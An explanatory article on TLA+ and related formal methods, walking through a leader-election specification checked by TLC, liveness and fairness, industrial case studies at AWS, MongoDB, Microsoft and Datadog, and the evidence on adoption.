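# Formal methods such as TLA+ for distributed systems: why engineers adopt them slowly, and how they can be paired with AI-generated code

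## What is a formal specification, and how does a model checker test it?

A formal specification is a mathematical description of what a system may do and what must be true of it, precise enough for a program to search it for errors. Engineers write one before the code or alongside it, mostly for the parts of a system where a mistake would be expensive and hard to find otherwise. The best-known specification language for distributed systems is TLA+ (Temporal Logic of Actions), which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport created. It is more than thirty years old, and most programmers have never used it. It drew a burst of attention in September 2026, when Boris Cherny, the inventor of the coding agent Claude Code, wrote that an AI model had used TLA+ to find race conditions, according to Computer Things' *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026). A race condition is an error that appears only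 when events happen in an unlucky order.

A distributed system is a set of computers that cooperate by sending messages, such as a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. The network may delay, lose or reorder any message, and any machine may crash between two steps and restart later with part of its memory lost. Events can therefore happen in many orders that cause errors.

Ordinary testing is poorly suited to distributed systems, where the result depends on the order of events as well as the input. If three machines each process four messages, the twelve events can interleave in 34,650 ways, not counting crashes or lost messages. Each test run exercises only one of those orders, and runs on a quiet test network tend to repeat the same few. Lamport adds in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that engineers who find a design error after writing the code usually patch the case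 they saw, which is unlikely to remove every instance of the problem.

Such errors can go unnoticed in published work for a long time. PaxosLease, a protocol published in 2012, lets a group of machines grant one of them exclusive ownership of something for a limited time. Two open-source systems implemented it, but nobody ran a model checker on it until *PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026), which found subtle bugs in both the description and the code.

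### An election among three machines

*The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the following example. It is a tutorial from Reasonable, a company that trains AI models for this kind of work. Three computers, a, b and c, must agree on a leader, and there must never be two leaders at once. The tutorial presents its election as an interactive game. Here is one way to write down such an election.

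A specification describes a model, meaning a simplified version of the system, and the first decision is what the model contains.

```
CONSTANTS Machine, None
VARIABLES vote, leaders
```

`Machine` is the set of machines, and `None` means "no vote yet". The variable `vote` records which machine each one has voted for, and `leaders` is the set of machines that have declared themselves leader. A state is the values of all variables at one moment. In this model, that means each machine's vote and the set of declared leaders, with no network cables or clocks.

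```
Init == /\ vote = [m \in Machine |-> None]
        /\ leaders = {}
```

The sign `==` introduces a definition and `/\` means "and". In the initial state no machine has voted and there is no leader.

An action is a rule that defines which steps from one state to the next are possible. In TLA+, a prime mark denotes a variable's value in the next state, so `vote` is the value before the step and `vote'` is the value after it.

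```
Stand(m) == /\ vote[m] = None
            /\ vote' = [vote EXCEPT ![m] = m]
            /\ leaders' = leaders
```

A machine that has not voted may stand for election, and when it does, it votes for itself. `EXCEPT` means that all other votes stay the same.

```
Vote(m, c) == /\ vote[m] = None
              /\ vote[c] = c
              /\ vote' = [vote EXCEPT ![m] = c]
              /\ leaders' = leaders
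```

A machine `m` that has not voted may vote for a machine `c` that is standing.

```
Majority(c) ==
  2 * Cardinality({m \in Machine : vote[m] = c}) > Cardinality(Machine)

Win(c) == /\ Majority(c)
          /\ leaders' = leaders \cup {c}
          /\ vote' = vote
```

`Cardinality` is the size of a set. If more than half of the machines have voted for `c`, then `c` may join the set of leaders. A last definition ties the actions together:

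```
Next == \E m, c \in Machine : Stand(m) \/ Vote(m, c) \/ Win(c)
```

The sign `\E` means "there exists" and `\/` means "or". A step of the system is any one of these actions, by any machine.

`Next` doesn't specify which action comes first or how likely each one is, so a model without a network can still cover network problems. A slow message is a `Vote` step that happens late, and a permanently crashed machine is one that takes no further steps. A behaviour is a sequence of states that represents one possible run of the system. Together, the initial condition and the actions determine all possible behaviours.

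What remains is the requirement itself:

```
OneLeader == Cardinality(leaders) <= 1
```

"There is at most one leader" is an invariant, a statement that must hold in every reachable state, meaning any state that some run can reach from the initial state.

### How TLC searches the states

A model checker uses a search to test whether `OneLeader` holds, as most people would guess from reading the rules. The standard model checker for TLA+ is TLC, which Yuan Yu wrote although Lamport had warned him that it would be impossible. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) first reported on it. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) lists four new alternatives that had appeared by December 2026.

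TLC needs a short configuration file next to the specification. For the election, the file sets `Machine` to a, b and c and names `OneLeader` as the invariant. Lamport (2002) describes TLC's procedure in *Specifying Systems*. TLC keeps a graph of all the states it has found and a queue of states whose successors it has not yet computed. It starts by computing the initial states and testing the invariant in each. Then it takes the first state from the queue, computes every state that one step can lead to, tests the invariant in each, and adds any new ones to the graph and the end of the queue. It stops when a test fails or the queue is empty.

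In the election, the search starts from one state, in which nobody has voted. One step leads to three states, because a, b or c may stand. From those three, TLC reaches nine new states, then sixteen, then another nine, and after that every step leads back to a state already in the graph. `OneLeader` is true in all 38 states. Mészáros and colleagues give the same number of states for their three-machine model. There are more runs than states, since many runs pass through the same state, but TLC examines each state only once.

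To save memory, TLC stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. Two different states could share a fingerprint, and TLC would then skip one of them. Lamport says this is very unlikely unless the model has billions of states, and TLC prints an estimate of the probability at the end of a run.

One of the 38 states is a dead end. If a, b and c all stand, each has voted for itself, none has a majority, and no further action is possible. TLC reports such a state as a deadlock unless the user turns that check off, which is necessary here to see all 38 states. The dead end does not break `OneLeader`, but it is still a defect in the design, discussed below.

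### A machine that votes twice

Now delete one line, the condition `vote[m] = None` in the action `Vote`. A machine that has already voted may then vote again, and its new vote replaces the old one. TLC finds a violation and prints a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in a forbidden state. One such run goes like this:

| Step | Action | Vote of a | Vote of b | Vote of c | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
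| start | | none | none | none | none |
| 1 | a stands | a | none | none | none |
| 2 | b stands | a | b | none | none |
| 3 | c votes for a | a | b | a | none |
| 4 | a wins | a | b | a | a |
| 5 | c votes for b | a | b | b | a |
| 6 | b wins | a | b | b | a, b |

Every step is legal under the altered rules. At step 4, machine a has two of the three votes and correctly declares itself leader. Machine b does the same at step 6. The fault is in step 5, where c takes back a vote that a's leadership depended on. A run needs at least six steps to produce two leaders, because each has to stand for election, receive a vote from another machine, and win. Mészáros and colleagues also obtain a six-step counterexample from the same rule change.

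A machine can vote twice if it crashes, forgets its first vote and restarts. PaxosLease faces this danger because the machines that grant ownership keep their grants only in memory. The protocol therefore makes a restarted machine stay silent for a while. Trencséni used TLC to find out how long the silence must last. In small configurations with equally fast clocks, an exhaustive search found no violation when the silence lasted as long as the owner's lease, but found a run with two owners when it was one time unit shorter. Other weakened rules failed only after long sequences of steps. One counterexample has 43 states and involves a release, two restarts and a badly timed stale message. A tester would be very unlikely to hit on that sequence, let alone reproduce it.

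### Why the checks cover only small systems

The result for the correct election covers only three machines, the number set in the configuration file. The same specification has 762 reachable states with five machines, 23,634 with seven, and 1,092,122 with nine. (The tutorial also gives more than a million for nine.) This growth is called state explosion, and here each extra pair of machines multiplies the count, first by 20, then by 31, then by 46.

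TLC can check a million states easily, but the election is a simplified example. In a real protocol, each machine also has a log, timers and a queue of incoming messages, and the possible values of each multiply the number of states. In *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta*, Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022) measured this growth for an algorithm that machines on a ring use to detect when all of them have finished their work. With three machines, TLC found 1.3 million states in 42 seconds. With four, it found 219 million and took about 50 minutes. They call six machines hopeless. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of work on consensus protocols, describes a TLC check that failed at four machines, one of them malicious, because the number of states immediately grew too large.

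The time a model checker takes depends on the number of possible steps between states as well as the number of states. *A primer on formal verification and TLA+* compares two models of a 24-hour clock, each with 86,400 states, one for each second of the day. The first clock ticks normally, which gives 86,399 steps, and TLC checks it in four seconds. The second clock's display may jump ahead to any later time, which raises the number of steps to 3.7 billion, and TLC takes 40 minutes.

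Some models have infinitely many states. This happens even with two machines if a machine may send any number of messages, so the engineer has to add a bound, such as at most three waiting messages per machine. A TLC result therefore always covers only the numbers of machines, messages and values set in the model.

Experience, more than theory, is the reason to trust a check of three machines when the real cluster has thirty. Design errors usually show up in small instances, provided the search covers every corner case in them. Konnov and colleagues agree, but they also planted an error in the ring algorithm that is harmless with up to three machines and breaks the algorithm with four or more. A team that checked only three machines would have missed it. Konnov and colleagues call choosing the model's size "a matter of engineering judgment".

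Several techniques help checkers handle larger models. The machines in the election are interchangeable, so a state in which only a stands is equivalent to one in which only b stands. If TLC treats such states as one, the 38 states shrink to ten. TLC can also follow random runs instead of checking every state, though it may then miss errors. On the ring algorithm with seven machines, random runs of two or three seconds usually exposed each of six errors that Konnov and colleagues had seen while teaching. Another checker, Apalache, turns all runs up to a given length into logical constraints and passes them to a solver instead of listing states one by one. It also slows down sharply as the number of machines and steps increases.

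### Safety, liveness and fairness

`OneLeader` is a safety property, which means it requires that something bad never happens. In *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, Lamport (2019) gives the exact criterion that if a behaviour violates a safety property, some finite initial part of it already does. We can therefore identify the step where the violation occurred, which is why the table above could stop at step 6.

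A system that does nothing passes every safety check that its initial state passes. Suppose a typing error turns the first condition of `Stand` into `vote[m] = m`, so that a machine may stand only if it has already voted for itself. Then no machine can ever stand, so none can vote or win. The initial state is the only reachable one, and it has no leaders, so `OneLeader` holds. With the deadlock test off, TLC reports success, and the only visible clue is the state count, which is 1 instead of 38. Lamport makes the same point about locks in *Session 9 Liveness*. If no process ever enters the part of a program that only one may enter at a time, then there are never two in it.

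Liveness properties close this hole. They require that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of a run can violate them, since the good thing might still come. TLA+ expresses both kinds of property with operators that apply to whole behaviours:

- `[]P`, read "always P", is true if P holds now and in every later state. The safety requirement is `[]OneLeader`.
- `<>P`, read "eventually P", is true if P holds now or in some later state. `<>(leaders # {})` means that sooner or later there is a leader; the sign `#` stands for "is not equal to".
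- `P ~> Q`, read "P leads to Q", is true if every state where P holds is also a state where Q holds, or comes before one. With P as "some machine is standing" and Q as "there is a leader", it means that no candidacy ends in nothing.

The operators combine. `<>[]P` means that P eventually becomes true and stays true, which suits an algorithm that should settle on a result. `[]<>P` means that, however long the system has run, P will be true at some later point.

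Liveness checks tend to fail at first because TLA+ allows any system to pause forever, which surprises beginners. The tutorial page *Temporal Properties* has a program that keeps adding and removing servers, and a property that one particular server will eventually be offline. TLC rejects the property with a run in which the program just stops, as if it had crashed. To exclude such runs, the specification needs a fairness condition, an assumption that possible actions are not postponed forever. Under weak fairness, an action must eventually happen if it stays possible without a break. Under strong fairness, an action must eventually happen even if it only becomes possible again and again, with breaks in between. For example, when several processes compete for one lock, others may keep taking it whenever it becomes free, so one process never has a continuous chance to take it. Only strong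 fairness guarantees that this process eventually gets the lock.

With weak fairness, the full specification of the election reads:

```
vars == <<vote, leaders>>
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ WF_vars(Next)
```

A run starts in the initial state, each step is one of the actions or leaves everything unchanged, and the system does not stop while some action could still change something. TLC still rejects `<>(leaders # {})`. Its counterexample is the dead end from earlier, in which a, b and c stand in turn and then nothing more can happen. No fairness condition helps, because there is no possible action for it to apply to. The design has to change, and real protocols are designed differently. In *VoteProof*, a specification on Lamport's website, machines vote in numbered rounds, at most once per round, so they can vote again in a later round if one has no winner.

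Many engineers skip liveness. Lamport advises learning safety first because, he says, systems more often do something wrong than fail to act, and those errors are harder to find. TLC can also miss liveness violations. When an engineer bounds an infinite model, the bound can cut off the endless runs that would have shown the violation, and TLC then reports no error. Lamport recommends testing the set-up with a liveness property known to be false.

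### Writing, checking and proving

"We verified it with TLA+" can describe three different amounts of work. The smallest is to write the specification and run nothing. This has some value because the notation leaves no room for vagueness. *A primer on formal verification and TLA+* describes reconstructing the replication protocol of Kafka, a widely used messaging system, largely from its code, because no single description of the protocol existed. The resulting specification provided the material for a proper description in English.

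Model checking adds a search that is complete within its bounds but gives no guarantee beyond them. *TraceFix* (2026), a system that checks how AI agents coordinate, relies on TLC to cover every ordering of events within those bounds, with "nothing sampled or approximated".

A proof covers every size at once. The usual method resembles induction in school mathematics. One shows that a statement holds in the initial state and that no action can make it false, and it follows that the statement holds forever. A statement with both features is an inductive invariant. `OneLeader`, although true, is not one. Picture a state in which a is leader while b and c have both voted for b. There is one leader, so `OneLeader` holds, and yet a single `Win(b)` step breaks it. The election can never reach that state, but the induction has no way to use this fact until somebody states it. What the proof needs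 is a stronger statement:

```
Backed == \A l \in leaders : Majority(l)
```

The sign `\A` means "for all", so `Backed` is true when every leader has the votes of a majority. At the start there are no leaders, so `Backed` holds. `Stand` and `Vote` only fill in a vote that was empty, so no leader loses one. `Win` adds a leader only if it has a majority. `Backed` is therefore always true. Suppose there were two leaders. Each would have votes from more than half of the machines, so at least one machine would have voted for both. That is impossible, because `vote` holds only one value per machine. This argument does not depend on the number three. It fails for the broken version because `Vote` can take a vote away from a sitting leader there.

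This proof fits in a paragraph because the election is tiny. For a real protocol, the stronger statement may run to many lines, and finding it is the hard part. The TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS) verifies such proofs. A person writes the argument as a hierarchy of small steps, and TLAPS passes each one to an automatic prover. The effort does not grow with the number of states, but writing the proof takes expertise. According to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post about a set of proof tasks for AI agents, for a long time the result in practice was that "almost everyone model checks and almost nobody proves".

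Projects often mix the methods. Trencséni checked the PaxosLease protocol with TLC and used TLAPS only for the arithmetic behind its time limits. The general argument that there is never more than one owner is written in prose and has not been machine-checked.

### Related languages

Several languages related to TLA+ differ in how engineers write a specification and what the tool does with it. PlusCal, also by Lamport, looks like a simple programming language, and a translator turns it into TLA+ that TLC can check. Quint keeps the logic of TLA+ but adds types and a syntax close to ordinary code. In P, engineers describe a system as a set of state machines that send each other events, and a checker explores the orders in which the events can arrive. In Alloy, they describe a system as sets and relations, and the tool searches for counterexamples up to a chosen size, which makes Alloy popular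 for data structures and access rules.

All four describe a design, and checking that the running program matches it is a separate problem. Dafny puts the specification and the program in one language. The programmer states what each function must achieve, and a verifier tries to prove that the code does so. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, an existing language for fast, low-level software. Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026) places Verus halfway between a model checker, which runs automatically, and a proof written by hand. Lean is a general proof assistant for both mathematics and software. Neither Verus nor Lean has the operators "always" and "eventually" built in, so engineers must define them or use a library that does before they can prove, for example, that an election eventually produces a leader.

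## What has TLA+ achieved in industrial distributed systems?

The longest public record of TLA+ in industry comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, where engineers began to write specifications in 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), six engineers who took part, reported in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. They gave figures for six components:

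| System | Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs, with counterexamples of up to 35 steps |
| EBS | Volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
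| Lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | More confidence, but the check missed a liveness bug |
| Lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One bug, and confirmation that an aggressive optimisation was safe |

S3 stores files, DynamoDB is a database and EBS provides virtual disks. The lock manager is an internal service that lets only one process at a time use a given resource.

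DynamoDB is the most informative case because Tim Rath, who created its replication mechanism, had already tried the usual alternatives. He had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, run long stress tests on real hardware, and written detailed informal proofs that exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+, wrote the specification in a couple of weeks and ran TLA+'s model checker, TLC, on ten rented machines with eight cores each. TLC found that the database could lose data if a certain sequence of failures and recoveries interleaved with other work. Nobody had noticed the bug in design reviews, code reviews or testing, and the shortest run that shows it has 35 steps.

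Newcombe and colleagues argue that a 35-step accident could happen in practice, because AWS engineers had seen combinations of events at least as complicated in production. S3 alone was handling 1.1 million requests per second by then. At that rate, a fault that strikes one request in a trillion occurs about every ten days.

Another case allows a rough comparison with testing. Bogdan Munteanu chose an algorithm with a known bug that had gone unnoticed in several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. He needed two weeks to learn TLA+ and write the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. TLC also showed that the problem could still occur in a different run with the fix his team had already designed and reviewed, and only a stronger fix passed.

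The engineers also used TLA+ to make systems faster. Removing a lock reduces waiting but allows new orders of events, some of which may be harmful. With a specification, an engineer can change one action and rerun the check. AWS teams removed or narrowed locks and relaxed message-ordering rules, which they say they would not otherwise have dared to do. Chris Newcombe specified another engineer's replication system and understood it well enough afterward to propose a change that greatly reduced write latency. The article gives no measurements of these gains.

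### Amazon's move to P

In their talk *TLA+ at AWS*, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), two AWS employees, reported that the company's code repositories contained more than 100 TLA+ models, but they called the use of TLA+ "sporadic". An engineer with a hard concurrency problem would hear about the language, learn it, write a model, fix the protocol and move on. The models were not part of AWS's daily process for testing and releasing code, and the speakers listed "avoiding code drift" among the weaknesses of TLA+.

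Many teams took up a different language, P, which AWS has developed since 2019. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers had struggled to become productive with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than like a program. The 2015 article, which Marc Brooker also co-wrote, was more optimistic and put the learning time at two to three weeks. P's communicating state machines resemble the small services that Amazon's developers already build, and the teams behind S3, EBS, DynamoDB and the Aurora database have all used it. Ankush Desai is one of P's creators, so he has an interest in its success.

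The best-known project in P changed what S3 guarantees to its customers. Until December 2020, a program could store a new version of an object in S3, read it back and receive the old version. To prevent this, the S3 team had to change the protocols of the index that records where every object is stored. They modelled the new design in P and removed several design errors early in development. Brooker and Desai don't report how many errors there were or how much effort the work took.

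Engineers modelled Aurora's commit protocol in both P and TLA+. A commit protocol makes a transaction that touches several machines take effect on all of them or none. While writing the models, the engineers found a way to reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half, or from four consecutive messages to three, without giving up any safety property. Brooker and Desai do not report how much time this saved in practice.

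Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict from a specification the failures in which a system follows its protocol but customers cannot use it. For example, when a server slows down briefly, its clients may time out and resend their requests, and the extra load slows the server further. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai ranked this kind of failure among the main causes of cloud outages. AWS now studies it with simulations, some of which reuse existing TLA+ and P models.

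### New designs at Microsoft, MongoDB and Datadog

Engineers elsewhere have also used TLA+ to find errors in a design before anyone writes the code. In *Using TLA⁺ at Work*, Andrew Helwer describes a small example from 2017, from his work on the Microsoft service that translates internet names into addresses for the Azure cloud. The service's database ran on clusters of five machines, with one leader in each cluster answering all requests. The team wanted the other four machines to answer read requests too. But a machine falls far behind while it saves a snapshot of the database, so only one should take a snapshot at a time. In Helwer's design, the leader grants one machine a time-limited lease to take snapshots and announces the lease to the cluster as an ordinary transaction.

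Helwer added what he thought was a clever optimisation. A leader never takes snapshots, so if the machine with the lease becomes leader, it may give the lease to another machine at once. TLC found a twelve-step run with three machines in which this goes wrong:

- The second machine receives the lease, becomes leader, passes the lease to the third machine and crashes.
- After restarting, it replays the old transaction that gave it the lease and has not yet seen the newer one.
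- The third machine reads the newer transaction, and both now believe they may take a snapshot.

Helwer removed the optimisation and the check passed. The project took slightly less than a month, including a handful of days of coding. The error had little to do with the two parts of the design that had worried him beforehand. The stakes were lower than at DynamoDB, since two simultaneous snapshots would have caused stale answers but no data loss. Helwer now sells TLA+ consulting and advertises it at the end of his account.

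MongoDB used TLC more aggressively, to help design a protocol. Its database keeps copies of the data on several machines, and in 2019 the company needed a new protocol for adding and removing machines. The election in the previous section was safe because any two majorities share a machine, but this is certain only while the set of machines stays the same. The old protocol had known bugs, and MongoDB (2025) describes how its engineers specified that protocol, then added one rule at a time and checked each version with TLC.

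Their first rule was that every majority of the old set must share a machine with every majority of the new set. TLC found a counterexample within seconds. Machine n1 starts as the only member and elects itself leader. It adds n2 and then n3, and each change obeys the rule. But n2 and n3 now form a majority of the three machines, so they can elect n2 while n1 is still acting as leader. The rule fails because it only requires majorities of consecutive sets to overlap, and a majority of the third set need not include n1.

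TLC took several hours to find a counterexample to a later version. The final version passed runs that took 20 hours and covered more than 800 million states, with clusters of four and five machines. The design took two weeks. Three to four developers then delivered the project in three months, and MongoDB reports no significant protocol bugs since. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) added a machine-checked safety proof, so the result no longer depends on the size of the clusters in the model. The outcome is notable because experts have got this kind of protocol wrong. Raft, the widely used protocol on which MongoDB's replication is based, had a critical bug in one of its own methods for changing the set of machines, which nobody discovered until more than a year after publication.

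Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had a more mixed experience with a message queue called Courier, described in *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing* (Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim, 2024). Courier must never lose a message. Each must either reach a receiver, which then deletes it, or end up in a separate queue for undeliverable messages. The engineers wrote this as a liveness property of the form `<>[]P`, where P means that the deleted and undeliverable messages together equal the number sent. TLC searched 5,515,710 states and found no violation.

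The design then failed in performance tests, for a reason the model did not cover. The newest messages always landed on the same storage machine, so Courier could not handle enough traffic to be worth its cost. The engineers spread the messages randomly across the machines and added a sequencer, a process that periodically puts them back in order for delivery. When they updated the specification, TLC found that the property no longer held. In the counterexample, a receiver asks for messages three times and gives up before the sequencer has loaded the one that is waiting.

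Datadog's engineers kept the design and concluded that their property had been too strict, because the message is still safe in the database at the end of that run and the real sequencer runs every three seconds. They also took the model as assurance that the redesign had introduced no other kinds of failure. A failed check cannot give that assurance, because TLC stops when it finds a violation. The team does not report a new run with a corrected property.

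### Explaining faults in running systems

Teams have also specified systems that were already in production. MongoDB had a series of bugs in the rule machines use to decide that a log entry is committed, meaning the system will never undo it. Schultz gives the history in *Fixing a MongoDB Replication Protocol Bug with TLA+*. In 2016 engineers discovered that machines could mark entries as committed too early, and they fixed it. In 2018 they found that the fix sometimes prevented machines from committing entries at all. The next modification let machines copy from each other in a circle and get stuck. A further proposal had another liveness bug.

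The engineers then wrote a specification of fewer than 350 lines. TLC found many of these bugs within seconds or minutes. To reproduce the original bug, it searched about 50,000 states, which took less than a minute on a laptop. The engineers also found that the 2016 fix had never been fully correct. It was safe with three machines but not with five, and this safety bug had gone unnoticed for more than two years. This is a real case of the danger that Konnov and colleagues illustrated with a planted error.

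*Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) describes a specification, written at Microsoft, that covers the behavior Cosmos DB's users can observe and leaves out its internals. Cosmos DB keeps copies of data around the world and offers five levels of consistency, which let users choose between fresher answers and faster ones. The specification has 390 lines and took two person-months.

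The TLA+ specification led to corrections in Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft had written that one of the weaker consistency levels guaranteed that a client never sees writes out of order, but the specification allowed a client to read a newer value and then an older one. For example, suppose write A reaches copies 1, 2 and 3 of five, and the later write B reaches copies 1, 4 and 5. A client that reads from copy 5 and then from copy 2 sees B before A. Microsoft rewrote the passage. Hackett and colleagues also suspected that a dozen statements about geographical regions were redundant. Microsoft agreed for single reads and writes but kept the statements because they matter for transactions, which the specification leaves out.

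The same work explained a 28-day outage in another Azure service that affected thousands of subscriptions. One server wrote a task to Cosmos DB and put a notice in a queue. A second server picked up the notice, tried to read the task and sometimes found nothing. The original investigation attributed the failures to longer delays after engineers moved some of the traffic to another region. TLC produced a run showing a deeper fault. At the consistency level in use, a server is only sure to see a write if it presents that write's token, and the two servers did not share tokens. The error had therefore been there all along, and the change of region merely exposed it. Once the first server passed its token to the second in the model, the violation disappeared. The original investigator found the explanation plausible. Because the modelling was done after the outage, the case is evidence that TLA+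 can help with diagnosis. Nobody knows whether the team would have thought to model these two servers in advance.

A specification of a running system can also serve as an exact record of its guarantees. In *Modular verification of MongoDB Transactions using TLA+*, Schultz and Demirbas (2025) modelled transactions that span several groups of machines, a feature MongoDB had built up over several years. One of their runs, 27 states long, shows that under a weaker setting, a reader can receive the old version of the first value a transaction writes and the new version of the second.

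### Serious faults that specifications missed

AWS reports one missed bug in its table, a liveness bug in the lock-free data structure. The check passed because the engineers had not stated any liveness property.

More often, the specification is too coarse. ZooKeeper is an open-source service that other distributed systems use to coordinate their machines. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports six severe bugs in it, with consequences including data loss. The baseline specification could reveal only one of them because it treated some multi-step operations as single steps and left out processes that run concurrently within one machine. For instance, a model that saves a record and updates a counter in one step cannot represent a crash between the two. With the relevant parts specified in finer detail and the rest kept coarse,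 TLC found every bug in less than two minutes.

A specification can also be wrong about the system. An early draft of the Cosmos DB specification treated the strongest kind of write as a single step. TLC could not detect this error, and Joshua Rowe, a Cosmos DB engineer and co-author, corrected it from his own knowledge. The repair took two to three days. Hackett and colleagues concede that only a human reviewer could find any remaining error of this kind, because Cosmos DB is too large and complex to compare with the specification automatically.

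*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes both the strengths and the limits of using TLA+ in one project. The framework is Microsoft's platform for tamper-proof records, and its machines reach agreement using a modified version of Raft. The team found six serious bugs before any customer noticed them. TLC, the TLA+ model checker, found one of these after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. While the set of machines was changing, the code required a leader to win a majority of the old and new sets combined, instead of a majority in each. For example, if a cluster grew from three machines to seven, the four new machines could elect a leader without any votes from the original three.

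At first the specification did not help with other bugs, because it did not match the code. The team corrected safety violations that existed only in the specification, and checking the specification could not find some of the bugs in the code. One fix passed every test and entered the product, but months later, after the team had made the specification more accurate, a simulation showed that the fix was unsafe. The specification became much more useful when the team began to compare recorded runs of the code with it. MongoDB had tried something similar with its database server, but *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) reports that it was impractical there.

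### How good is the evidence?

Nearly all of these accounts come from engineers who chose to use TLA+ on their own project and then to write about it. Some have a further stake, such as Markus Kuppe, who co-authored both Microsoft papers and also develops the TLA+ tools. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer, 2024) covers industrial reports published from 2013 to 2023. The review started with 290 papers and kept 16 that described a real industrial case in enough detail. All 16 report benefits, and seven cite the Amazon article. Bögli and colleagues warn that their sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because hardly anyone publishes a paper about a project where TLA+ proved impractical. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche raised the same doubt about AWS, writing "survival bias?" on one of their slides.

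This bias does little to weaken the central claim that model checking has found serious errors that reviews and extensive testing had missed. A counterexample is a list of steps that anyone who knows the system can follow, however enthusiastic the author is. At Microsoft, Howard and colleagues turned a 34-state counterexample into a 150-line test, which confirmed that the real code misbehaved. At Amazon, Newcombe and Michael Deardeuff independently wrote quite different specifications of the same algorithm, and both specifications exposed the same bug. The evidence from DynamoDB and from MongoDB's faulty 2016 fix is just as specific.

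The average return on writing a specification can't be estimated, because no company has published how many of its specifications revealed no bugs. AWS had more than 100 models in 2023, but its detailed table covers six components. Teams also tend to specify the parts they already consider dangerous, so specifications of ordinary software would probably reveal fewer bugs. The reported effort, usually between two weeks and two months, mostly excludes work done after the check passes. Parthiban and colleagues find it "tedious" to keep models up to date, and for routine changes at Datadog they often rely on tests instead.

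The value of each discovery is also uncertain, because a bug that TLC finds might never have caused harm. The voting error in Microsoft's framework caused none in production because the operators happened to add and remove machines one at a time. Changing several at once could have led to two leaders.

None of these projects had a control group, such as a similar team that spent the same weeks on more testing. The closest comparison comes from chip design. *Industrial Use of TLA⁺*, a list kept by the TLA+ Foundation, which promotes the language, quotes a 2008 paper by Robert Beers of Intel. A verification team there used TLA+ on a new protocol that keeps a processor's memory caches consistent. A design lead credited the team with finding "hundreds of bugs" before engineers wrote the detailed hardware description. The unit then had the lowest number of bugs per line of that description, although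 it was new. This evidence covers only one unit of one chip, and its designers may also have differed from those of the other units in skill or care.

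## How many engineers use formal methods, and what do they say holds them back?

Nobody knows how many engineers use formal methods, because no census exists and the answer depends on what counts as one. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) counts type checking and automatic code analysis as formal methods. By that standard, nearly everyone who programs in a typed language uses them, but far fewer people write a specification and run a model checker on it.

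Hillel Wayne (2024), in *The Future of TLA+*, a mailing-list discussion, put the number of TLA+ specifications on GitHub at about 5,000. That count includes duplicates and excludes specifications that companies keep private, which are probably most of the industrial ones. If all 5,000 had different authors, and for each author ten more people had written specifications in private, the total would be 55,000 people, well under one per cent of the world's tens of millions of programmers. The factor of ten is a guess, but it would have to be several times higher for the share to reach one per cent.

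More people seem to be interested in TLA+ than use it. According to RepositoryStats' *tlaplus / tlaplus*, the TLA+ tools had 2,384 stars on GitHub in 2025, placing them in the top four per cent of the projects the site tracks, though starring a project only bookmarks it. Bögli and colleagues also found 261 different papers from 2013 to 2023 that matched their search terms for TLA+ and industry, and the number published rose by between three and four a year. They warn that this trend doesn't measure industrial use.

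Information about companies' use of formal methods is patchy. Marc Brooker (2024) listed Aurora, DynamoDB, Lambda and EBS among the AWS services where engineers use TLA+, but gave no numbers. Lamport's list of industrial users has no information about Intel more recent than 2014.

The experts whom Garavel and colleagues polled had a similar impression of formal methods in general. 64% called their impact on industrial software development a partial success, 29% a partial failure and only 3% a success. Chip design is the main exception. Several experts commented that hardware companies have used formal methods for years, with virtually no gap between research and practice.

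### Who answered the surveys

Several groups of researchers have asked people what holds back the use of formal methods. In *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (2013), Jennifer Davis reported Air Force-funded interviews in the US aerospace industry. For *A user study for evaluation of formal verification results and their explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues surveyed automotive engineers at Bosch. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), Chiari, Camilli and colleagues interviewed users of Dezyne, a commercial tool that checks designs for embedded software and generates C or C++ code from them. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed people who prove that code meets its specification, with tools such as Dafny, Verus and Lean.

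| Study | People | Who they were | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | 31 | 14 experts, 9 novices, 5 users and 3 managers of users, from nine organisations | Known interest in formal methods or experience with them |
| Garavel and colleagues | 130 of 170 invited | Leading experts, including three Turing Award winners | Conference roles, personal knowledge and a bibliography |
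| Kaleeswaran and colleagues | 41 | Bosch engineers, all with some knowledge of formal methods | Company mailing lists and referrals |
| Chiari and colleagues | 7 | Embedded-software engineers with at least six months' experience of Dezyne | Referrals from the company that sells Dezyne |
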